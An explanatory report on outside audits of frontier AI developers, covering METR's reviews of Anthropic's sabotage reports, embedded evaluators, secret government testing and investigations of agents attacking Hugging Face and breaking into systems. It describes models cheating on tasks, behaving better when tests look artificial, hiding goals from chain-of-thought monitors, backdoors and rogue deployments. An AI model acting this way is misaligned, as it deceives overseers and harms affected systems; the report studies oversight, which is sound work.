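The most obvious objection to private audits is that the developer hires the auditor. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee for the current audit is fixed. Brundage and colleagues share this concern, citing Enron and the German payments company Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients.

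Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts, which would make it harder for a company to shop around for an auditor who accepts weak terms. They also propose that auditors publish their financial ties and limit how much they earn from any one client. Other professions often consider an auditor's independence at risk when one client provides 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's annual fees. Because there are so few frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues think AI auditors may need a higher limit, which would weaken this protection.

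Removing the developer's control over auditors' pay would be more effective. Brundage and colleagues require this at AAL-3, and in January 2026 they called for progress by the end of the year on alternative ways to pay auditors. They also want a public tracker of each company's lead auditor and recent audit results. A company could still dismiss a critical auditor, but the tracker would make the change easy to notice.

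Even an auditor that the company doesn't pay can feel pressure, because it needs the company to let it in. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. They stood by their findings, but said that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Funding METR from a different source wouldn't have removed that worry. A legal duty to admit auditors would help more, especially if someone other than the developer selected them.

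### What became of the September 2026 pledges

Two of the largest developers have begun to offer deeper access voluntarily. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same and promised "employee-like access". Later that month OpenAI published its own principles for assessors, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

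The negotiations were harder than the pledges suggested. The Indian Express, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would pass trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that this account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. By then, more than 200 researchers had signed a public letter calling for evaluators to control their findings, have broad access and be safe from retaliation.

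On 15 October Anthropic announced an agreement with METR that came close to Amodei's proposal. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can dispute them publicly without revealing the redacted material.

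Not every outside evaluator at Anthropic is as free to publish as METR, which is at the top of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but can also publish without approval. Those in the bottom tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, started in the bottom tier.

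Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The comparison works for access but not for authority, because bank inspectors report to a regulator that can penalise the bank and that the bank doesn't choose, whereas Anthropic chose METR, which can't penalise it. However, Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent, so they can't own its shares or take its funding.

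OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine their own safety training or controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish findings.

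These arrangements are narrower than Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI must approve any employee Apollo has substantive conversations with. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

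Apollo has more freedom to publish than its access might suggest. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but can't ask for a removal because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction weakens its conclusions. The rule about interviews is stricter. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can report a refusal to confirm. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes these terms and welcomes the programme, but concludes that it doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge.

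At Anthropic, METR has much of the access that AAL-2 requires, and in some respects more. Apollo has some of that access at OpenAI, but it covers a narrower set of questions and only staff whom OpenAI has approved. Neither reaches AAL-3, under which auditors could examine anything and the developer wouldn't choose whom they interviewed.

METR works under different terms at the two companies. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment there would be narrower than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects that the company can dictate different terms to each assessor. The White House accord that both developers signed in September calls for independent evaluation but doesn't specify how to conduct it.

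## The case against counting tests the public cannot examine

METR and Apollo have accepted limits on what they can see and disclose, but both can publish a conclusion. CAISI lost that freedom in June 2026, and the NSA's new process has been secret from the start. Critics say this arrangement amounts to private advice, in which specialists tell an official what a model can do and the official decides whether to act. Such advice can be valuable, but if it is wrong or the official ignores it, hardly anyone could tell.

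Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, makes this case for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He thinks an evaluation should be a "second voice" that checks a developer's safety claims and tells the public whether they hold up. He concludes that a framework which raises more questions than it answers is worse than none. That goes too far if a secret test leads developers to fix a flaw in a widely used program before criminals find it, since the fix protects people who never hear of the test. His argument about assurance is stronger, because people can't reasonably feel safer because of a test they know nothing about.

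### Nobody outside can correct the method

Researchers often find flaws in a test by reading how someone else designed it. Londoño objects that independent scholars can't do this with the White House process, and don't know who the evaluators are, whether they are competent, or whether their assumptions are sound.

Suppose the NSA's benchmark gives a model 24 hours to break into each target. When OpenAI's security experts set Astra to work on a browser, it took 29 hours to produce its first working attack. A 24-hour test would have recorded a failure, which might have put the model below the government's threshold. An outside specialist could have pointed out the mistake from the time limit alone. If the limit is secret, only people inside the agency can raise the objection. The NSA employs many people who could, but they may share the assumptions of the colleagues who designed the test.

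A secret test can also leave out a danger. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside investigators published detailed accounts within about six weeks. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that is suing to obtain the government's testing rules, contrasts this openness with the official review. Its *Complaint* (2026) points out that the people now working on such failures can't tell whether the government tests for them, or whether their fixes conflict with federal requirements they haven't seen.

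### A "pass" with no known pass mark

*Baffling White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Google said in July it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. From this, customers can tell that officials had the model, but not whether they found a serious fault or whether Google fixed it.

Publishing the threshold in Executive Order 14409 would be of limited help, because the threshold only determines which models qualify for the government's early review. The order doesn't set a level at which a model becomes safe to sell, so when a company says its model "passed," the public rules don't define what that means.

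Londoño writes that when a product built on one of these models fails, the business that made it needs to know whether the fault lies in its own work or in the model, and a published evaluation would help it find out. He also asks whether a developer that made a false safety claim could still be liable for the damage if the government had approved the model. An injured customer would struggle to argue for liability without knowing what the officials had tested.

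Full publication would not resolve all of Londoño's worries. He asks how people will know that a model isn't seriously misaligned (pursuing goals its developers never intended) and that humans can keep it under control. The order's benchmark measures hacking ability, so publishing every score wouldn't tell them.

### Favours and punishments

A bank with early access to a powerful model can repair its systems before its competitors do, and a developer whose review goes quickly can start selling sooner. If officials grant these commercial advantages under rules nobody else can read, Londoño expects people to suspect that a company owes its approval to cronyism or political standing. He thinks the same suspicion will arise when officials declare a model unsafe, as they did with Anthropic's.

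Londoño initially called the order "a step in the right direction" when Trump signed it in June, but already thought the NSA director's discretion set a "dangerous precedent", according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*.

Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) more directly accuses the administration of using regulation to set companies against one another and of retaliating against AI companies that refused certain uses of their technology. The group's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) adds a possible financial motive, citing Wall Street Journal reporting that Trump takes a close personal interest in how much companies give to his political causes.

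None of this shows that a donation or a grudge has affected the review of any model. Anthropic's treatment could be read either way. The government took two of the company's models off the market on 12 June, but lifted the last controls on 30 June and then consulted the company on the draft framework. Without public rules, neither critics nor honest officials can show whether there was favouritism. If the rules were public, a reporter could compare how officials had treated two companies with similar models.

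### Faults that suit the executive

Writing for the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a technology think tank, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman discuss what government testers have reason to look for. They are concerned with models that have hidden objectives. One is a backdoor, which makes a model do something covert under a particular condition. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove the trigger failed and taught the models to hide their reasoning. Another is a secret loyalty, where a developer trains a model to advance somebody's interests whenever it can.

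Federal agencies and congressional offices now use commercial models to do research, write memos and summarise bills, and the armed forces use them to move faster from gathering intelligence to launching a strike. A model with a secret loyalty could overlook intelligence that incriminated the person it favoured. Dillingham and colleagues accept that the NSA and CAISI have every reason to catch a model that favours its developer or a foreign state, but see no such reason for an executive agency to look for loyalty to the executive itself.

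The executive also has a great deal of influence over developers. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four of them, worth up to $200 million each. The Commerce Department controls export licences for the chips they need, and the Justice Department can bring antitrust cases. A company might therefore supply a biased model without any official asking for it, hoping for a faster approval or a better contract.

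Dillingham and colleagues don't identify any commercial model with such a loyalty, so this argument is only about incentives. An agency that published everything would have the same reason not to look, so secrecy isn't the root of the problem. But its list of tests would show that it hadn't looked, and others could then press for the missing test or run it themselves.

FAI proposes that Congress set up its own technical team, with legal authority to test models and a duty to report to Congress and, where possible, the public. Until then, independent researchers would test the models on sale. That may not achieve much. In another experiment that Dillingham and colleagues describe, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked several teams to find it. The teams that succeeded had the model's weights and training data, while a team that could only question the model failed. Researchers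 who test a product on sale usually have no more access than the team that failed.

### How CAISI stopped publishing

The White House had intervened at CAISI before the order. In April it removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributes the decision partly to hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns used to work. In May the centre's announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI disappeared from its website.

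The Wall Street Journal first reported the publication halt about a week after Trump signed the order, in an article that Hindustan Times also ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. According to its unnamed sources, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government put the order into effect. The sources also said that the White House had ordered the removal of the May announcement. CAISI continued to test models and work with other agencies.

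The halt may have had as much to do with rivalry between offices as with protecting national security secrets. Some officials told the Journal that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over model evaluation, and some resented the order for giving a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The White House replied that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and working closely together.

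At least one senator questioned the halt before August, when the Associated Press says Congress began asking about it. Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 30 June, asking them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd supported the NSA's role, and his main concern was competition with China. CAISI's public reports had exposed security flaws in DeepSeek's models, which helped American businesses avoid them. His letter suggests that someone can favour a larger role for the intelligence agencies and still think the halt was a mistake.

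### A framework that only some companies have read

Officials finished the voluntary framework for reviewing models by the order's deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. A White House official accepted this distinction but said, in remarks The Next Web also carried, that the lack of classification didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

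OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft of the framework, and on 4 August White House staff went through the finished text with a group of companies. Companies that weren't invited didn't know what it contained, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That report did reveal that the government would keep models in high-security environments and log everyone who used them, and that officials from several offices would take part in the review. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether foreign governments might qualify as trusted partners. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that neither the public nor much of the industry knew the thresholds, the covered models or the partners.

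The companies with the most to gain from exploiting the framework have read it, while their smaller competitors and their customers have not. So the reason governments often give for secret rules, that companies would exploit published ones, doesn't explain this case well.

### The lawsuit and the thirty records

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires federal agencies to release records to anyone who requests them, unless an exemption applies. On 7 August Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, the legal authority for it and the names of the participating companies. It made similar requests about GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the order created. It sued on 1 September, and its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) asked the court to order the release of the records by 30 September, arguing that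 models were already going through the review and that the information would soon be too old to use.

Protect Democracy also alleges in its complaint that Congress hadn't seen these rules either, and argues that courts can't review government action they can't identify. If that is right, neither Congress nor the courts could oversee the rules on the public's behalf when the group filed its suit. That would weaken an obvious defence of secret testing, which is that elected representatives and judges can supervise it for the public. Committees of Congress do read other classified material.

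In mid-September the two sides agreed on a narrower request, covering the framework, the clearinghouse's terms for companies, the trusted partners and the legal authority. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government then declined to produce key documents despite this agreement. On 30 October it sent Protect Democracy an index, a list that describes each record and gives the legal ground for withholding it. It was withholding all 30 records, 60 pages in total, and said that it couldn't separate out any part for release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the entries:

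| Record | Date | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; presidential, internal or legal advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May 2026 | 7 | Presidential, internal or legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

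The government's grounds for withholding the framework are hard to reconcile with what officials said in August. FOIA's national security exemption applies only to classified information, and the White House official had described the framework as unclassified. Someone may have classified it since, or it may contain classified passages, such as the threshold. If only some passages are classified, one would expect the government to redact them and release the rest. The exemption for internal advice also fits poorly with a finished document that officials have shown to companies.

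The descriptions alone gave the public some new information. The first message about trusted partners dates from 25 June, so officials were approving partners more than five weeks before they finished the framework. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists it received, which suggests that a company's chance of early access may depend on already being a customer of the right developer. The only record the government identified on legal authority was the draft order itself. A statute may support the scheme, but the public still doesn't know which one officials rely on. The index lists nothing that sets out the clearinghouse's terms.

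Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds by 6 November.

### The centre and the White House

Two days later, the Associated Press reported that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The version on ABC News cites two former officials, who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. The centre had no permanent head at the time. Critics feared that someone might alter or tone down its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

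Two anonymous sources and an informal request are weak evidence of interference, and neither source said that anyone had changed a finding. But the centre stopped publishing before the new reporting line appeared, so outsiders cannot check for a change by comparing its later reports with its earlier ones, or with UK AISI's findings on the same models.

### Secret questions and secret rules

The White House has defended itself by saying that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*. Most of its critics agree. Londoño would withhold details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and Protect Democracy says it isn't seeking the classified benchmarks or thresholds. The critics object to secret rules, such as those for defining a covered model, reviewing one, and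 choosing partners. The White House's defence doesn't explain why these rules have to be secret.

The critics differ over the threshold for government review. Londoño sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one, whereas Protect Democracy's lawsuit doesn't ask for the threshold. If the group won every page it has requested, people could check who got early access and under what authority, but they still couldn't tell how capable a model has to be before the government reviews it.

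Officials have a better case for keeping the exact threshold secret than for withholding the framework. A precise list of the systems a model must break into might reveal which defences the NSA finds difficult, and a developer could use it to train a model to score just below the threshold. A general description would carry much less risk. The government could say, for example, that the framework covers any model able to take over a well-defended company network without human help, while keeping the targets and scores secret.

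Supporters of classified testing can also reply that secret advice gets results. Their best example is the NNSA's work with Anthropic, which led to a new safeguard. If a test counts only when outsiders can examine it, this work would not be scrutiny at all. It seems more accurate to call it scrutiny that gave the public little basis for judging how well it worked.

### Would cleared assessors answer the critics?

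The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has proposed a way to check the government's work without publishing it. It objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. This slightly overstates the NSA's control, because the order has the Treasury and CISA help develop the benchmark. But they are also executive agencies, and none of the three has the job of challenging the result.

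The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These research organisations, often run by a university or a non-profit, work mainly for a government sponsor. Examples include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities and technical staff. Their agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal is based on FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud computing services for its own use after an independent assessment. FAS concedes that the extra step would take time and resources, but considers this manageable.

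Cleared assessors would do most to correct flawed methods. They could see the targets, the time limits and the scores, and could tell the NSA that its test stopped too early. It is less certain how freely they would say so. FAS counts the centres' existing work with the agencies responsible for the benchmark as an advantage, but that work also gives the centres a reason to avoid offending those agencies. Under this plan, the Pentagon would choose who assesses the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon. A centre that depends on the Pentagon would be in much the same position as a private auditor that needs a developer's next contract.

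The assessors could confirm that officials had applied the same threshold to every company, which would be useful to the public if the assessors were allowed to announce it. But to understand a verdict, customers would still need some description of the threshold and of what the government did about models above it.

A separate part of the FAS plan would help more with favouritism. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISSI's parent body, would consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A regional electricity company that met the criteria and was refused access could then say so publicly and demand a reason. At present, it can't show that it qualified. Published criteria would also make it harder to limit early access to the developers' existing customers.

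The FAS plan does little to address model faults that benefit the executive branch. A research centre sponsored by the Pentagon has no more reason than the NSA to look for a model's secret loyalty to the president, and it would report its findings to the same branch. Cleared assessors who worked for Congress would have a better reason to look. They would also need the weights and training data, which a developer might be unwilling to hand over, so Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to give these assessors the legal authority to test.

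## What reviewers with confidential access have found and could report

Security-cleared assessors for government tests have only been proposed, but private reviewers have been reading developers' confidential evidence for more than a year. METR has documented this work best. It usually states what it saw, where it disagreed with the developer, and what control the developer had over publication.

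### An answer that changed after a follow-up question

METR began reviewing Anthropic's pilot sabotage report in August 2025 and published its review in October. Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted report, a draft critique by its own stress-testing staff, samples of data from tests of the models' behaviour, and the internal evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 fell below a capability threshold in its safety policy.

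METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions it wanted the company to confirm. Several concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which developers monitor for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to stop writing it down while continuing to behave badly, so METR asked how much pressure training had put on the chain of thought.

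Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence inside the company that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR didn't need to publish anything for this correction to happen.

Anthropic fixed other problems in the same way. An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, even though METR had added some new issues.

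The main remaining disagreement was whether Opus 4 could hide bad goals. Anthropic argued that the model would have to plan the deception in writing, where monitors could see it. METR replied that training could make concealment instinctive, so the model wouldn't need to write anything. METR considered this unlikely in practice and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

METR could check only some of what Anthropic told it. To look for misrepresentation, it asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's checklist answers. It had interviewed one by the time it published, and that employee's account broadly matched the answers. METR also used Anthropic's estimate of the increase in effective computing power between an earlier model and Opus 4 to help judge what Opus 4 could do, but it couldn't directly verify the estimate. On points like these, METR relied on the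 company's word, much as an AAL-1 auditor would.

### Private answers that raised new doubts

METR reviewed a second sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in February and March 2026. It saw five passages that Anthropic redacted from the public version, another draft internal critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but had two major disagreements with the reasoning.

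Anthropic had put Opus 4.6 in invented situations that might tempt a model with bad goals, and had found no sign of such goals. METR suspected that the model could tell these situations were artificial and behaved better because of it. METR had also found 19 runs on its own tasks in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. It therefore said it was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from this kind of assessment.

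METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of the limits of what the model could do on its own. The company relied mainly on a small staff survey.

Some of Anthropic's private answers reassured METR. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for anything that would reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of the tasks, but that a basic human check had found nothing more worrying among them. This and other details about the scan led METR to downgrade a significant issue to a minor one.

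Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention. In another answer, it told METR that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained errors nobody had caught. Anthropic made both admissions in private correspondence, and METR published them in its review.

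Anthropic revised its report after seeing the first draft of METR's review. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions of the report and recommends that readers start with the earlier review, because it covers the report as METR originally received it. Two significant issues and six minor ones from the first review do not appear in the second. If METR had published only the second review, readers wouldn't have known how many problems Anthropic's original report contained.

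METR also said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer judging a model before its release doesn't have this evidence.

### Sixteen employees and a missing answer

The staff survey mattered even more in METR's next review, which covered the part on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, because it couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the company based this judgement mainly on the survey.

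Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether modest improvements to the tools around Opus 4.6 could let it replace such a researcher within three months. Three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five again and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

Anthropic gave METR a non-public supplement with the survey questions and some details of the follow-up. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults:

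- The lowest probability that employees could choose was "less than 50 per cent". Someone who put the chance at 45 per cent would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 1 per cent.
- The survey began by telling employees that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy that calls for stronger protections. The key question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see".
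- Anthropic had followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk, which could have made them feel pressure to change their minds.
- One of those five employees never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no".

Any reader could have objected to a sample of 16, and Anthropic had already disclosed the follow-up, but the public couldn't have discovered the miscount. METR (2026) called the miscount a significant issue in its original review, then removed that point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, though nothing in the summaries suggested that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

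METR agreed that the risk was very low but called the evidence in Anthropic's report "inadequate" to establish this. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone. It was persuaded partly by its own tests and by months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

METR also objected to the structure of the argument. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation, but AI could speed up research dramatically before then. For example, progress could become much faster if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, even if people still chose the direction of the research.

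### What Anthropic could redact or block

Anthropic had some control over the publication of all three reviews.

| METR's review | Redactions in Anthropic's report | Anthropic's power over the review | Changes before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Small and marked in the text; METR considered them justified | Review under a non-disclosure agreement, on the informal understanding that its purpose was to prevent leaks | None that Anthropic required |
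| March 2026 | Five, all marked; METR considered them reasonable but thought part of one could be public | Redaction, plus a general right to veto publication | METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model |
| May 2026 | None that Anthropic asked METR to assess | Redaction, plus a general right to veto publication | No redactions |

For the two sabotage reports, METR checked whether Anthropic's stated reasons for each redaction were true and whether they justified withholding the text from the public. In the March review, METR found that one of the four passages Anthropic had labelled as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. This was a small mistake, but readers of the public version couldn't have spotted it.

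These checks cover only what Anthropic marked as redacted, but a company can also leave material out of a report without marking the omission. METR did not assess whether the facts it learned in private correspondence belonged in the March report, nor did it assess the omission of non-public evidence from the February risk report. Its approval of the redactions therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic published everything it reasonably could.

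METR has said that it wants developers to be able to redact secrets but not veto a whole review. In October 2026, Anthropic still had a veto over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), because the three METR researchers had agreed to do the work before Anthropic announced better terms for outside evaluators. The researchers had to rely entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the researchers did not change any of their conclusions while the company was reviewing their text.

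OpenAI's terms have sometimes been stricter. OpenAI had to approve METR's 2025 account of GPT-5, as with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said this condition applied to none of the other reports on its website at the time.

These accounts show no sign that Anthropic used its veto. Its tolerance of the May review is especially good evidence that a reviewer can criticise a developer's reasoning under such terms. But a reviewer who knows about a veto may soften a criticism before the developer reads it. METR denies changing its conclusions or tone because of the publication process in October 2025, but outsiders can't check that.

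### The right to leave without telling anyone

METR got more editorial freedom for its Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, it assessed the risk of "rogue deployments", in which AI agents inside a company keep running without people's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited chains of thought, along with information about how the company used and monitored AI.

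METR concluded that agents at the time could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't make one that would be hard to shut down. This conclusion was more worrying than those in its earlier reviews, and it concerned systems the public could not test.

METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information could appear in the public report. METR didn't need the companies' approval for the public report as a whole, but it showed them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

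But METR had agreed that any company could withdraw for any reason before it approved the release of any non-public information, and that METR would not reveal that the company had taken part. If a fifth company had joined, received an alarming private report and left, the published report would look the same. Nothing suggests that this happened, but readers can't rule it out.

METR disclosed that a company had redacted or anonymised information only when METR judged that information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It admits that this judgment was subjective and says that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

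METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". METR needs good relationships with the companies, and this affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, though customers choosing between their products would probably want them.

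METR stands by its conclusions and considers the pilot a large improvement on earlier arrangements. The right of silent exit may have helped persuade four competitors to open their systems to the same reviewer. But it means the report is better evidence about the industry's risks than about how companies respond to bad news.

### What a reader can infer from silence

An invented example shows how much unpublished findings matter. Suppose that 1,000 AI systems go through confidential review and 200 of them have a serious flaw. If the reviewer detects 60 per cent of the flawed systems and never raises a false alarm, it finds 120 and misses 80.

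If the reviewer publishes every finding, the public hears about those 120. Of the other 880, 80 have a serious flaw, so hearing nothing bad about a model lowers the chance that it has one from 20 per cent to about 9 per cent.

Now suppose that only 30 per cent of the findings become public, because developers block the rest or withdraw. The public hears about 36 flawed systems, but not about the other 84 that the reviewer found or the 80 that the reviewer missed. That leaves 164 flawed systems among the 964 that the public has heard nothing bad about. Each of those 964 has about a 17 per cent chance of being flawed, so the public learns very little from hearing nothing bad about a system.

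Better access would not make up for withheld findings. If it let the reviewer detect 90 per cent of flaws, but the reviewer still published only 30 per cent of its findings, the chance that a model had a flaw when the reviewer reported none would be about 15 per cent. A reader would learn more from the weaker reviewer who published everything.

Private reviews could still make these systems safer. If the developers fixed all 84 flaws they kept secret, only the 80 that the reviewer missed would remain, leaving about 8 per cent of the 964 systems flawed. But the public would have no way to tell whether the developers had fixed all 84 flaws or none.

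Announcing each review in advance would help. If the public knew that a review had begun, and reviewers always published favourable results, a missing report would be a warning, though reports can also be late for innocent reasons. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic let METR disclose its ongoing reviews of the company's reports, so people could have asked what had happened if Anthropic had vetoed a review. The right to withdraw silently from the Frontier Risk Report removed that safeguard.

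The 30 per cent figure is only an illustration. Nobody outside the companies and their reviewers knows what share of serious findings stays secret, and the share may be very small.

### Investigating incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee investigate on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of their access. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. After the investigators reported that some of the data was unclear or incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total, and gave them a broader set of records.

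The reviewers ended up with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. This was far too much to read in six days, so they did much of the analysis with AI agents, which they warn were often unreliable. METR spent about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models.

OpenAI set the dates the outside investigation covered. It did not cover earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's internal investigation, or OpenAI's planned fixes. The public therefore got an outside account of what the agents had done, but no outside judgement of whether OpenAI's response was adequate.

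METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR included labeled paraphrases of some of the others. The missing quotations matter because the investigators were trying to explain why the agents acted as they did, and a paraphrase already contains some of the investigator's interpretation.

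OpenAI also commented on the draft, and in response METR made corrections and changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone. METR had said that the publication process did not affect the tone of its October 2025 review of Anthropic. The changes to the OpenAI report may have made it fairer, but readers can't compare its drafts the way they can with METR's reviews of Opus 4.6.

Anthropic agreed to broader access for an investigation of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during tests. According to Anthropic (2026), METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees are allowed to share confidential information with it. The agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

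The investigation exposed an error before METR had reached any findings. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and announced three incidents in July. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, employees noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It might have found the missing transcripts eventually, but it found them in August because it had to prepare transcripts for an outside reviewer.

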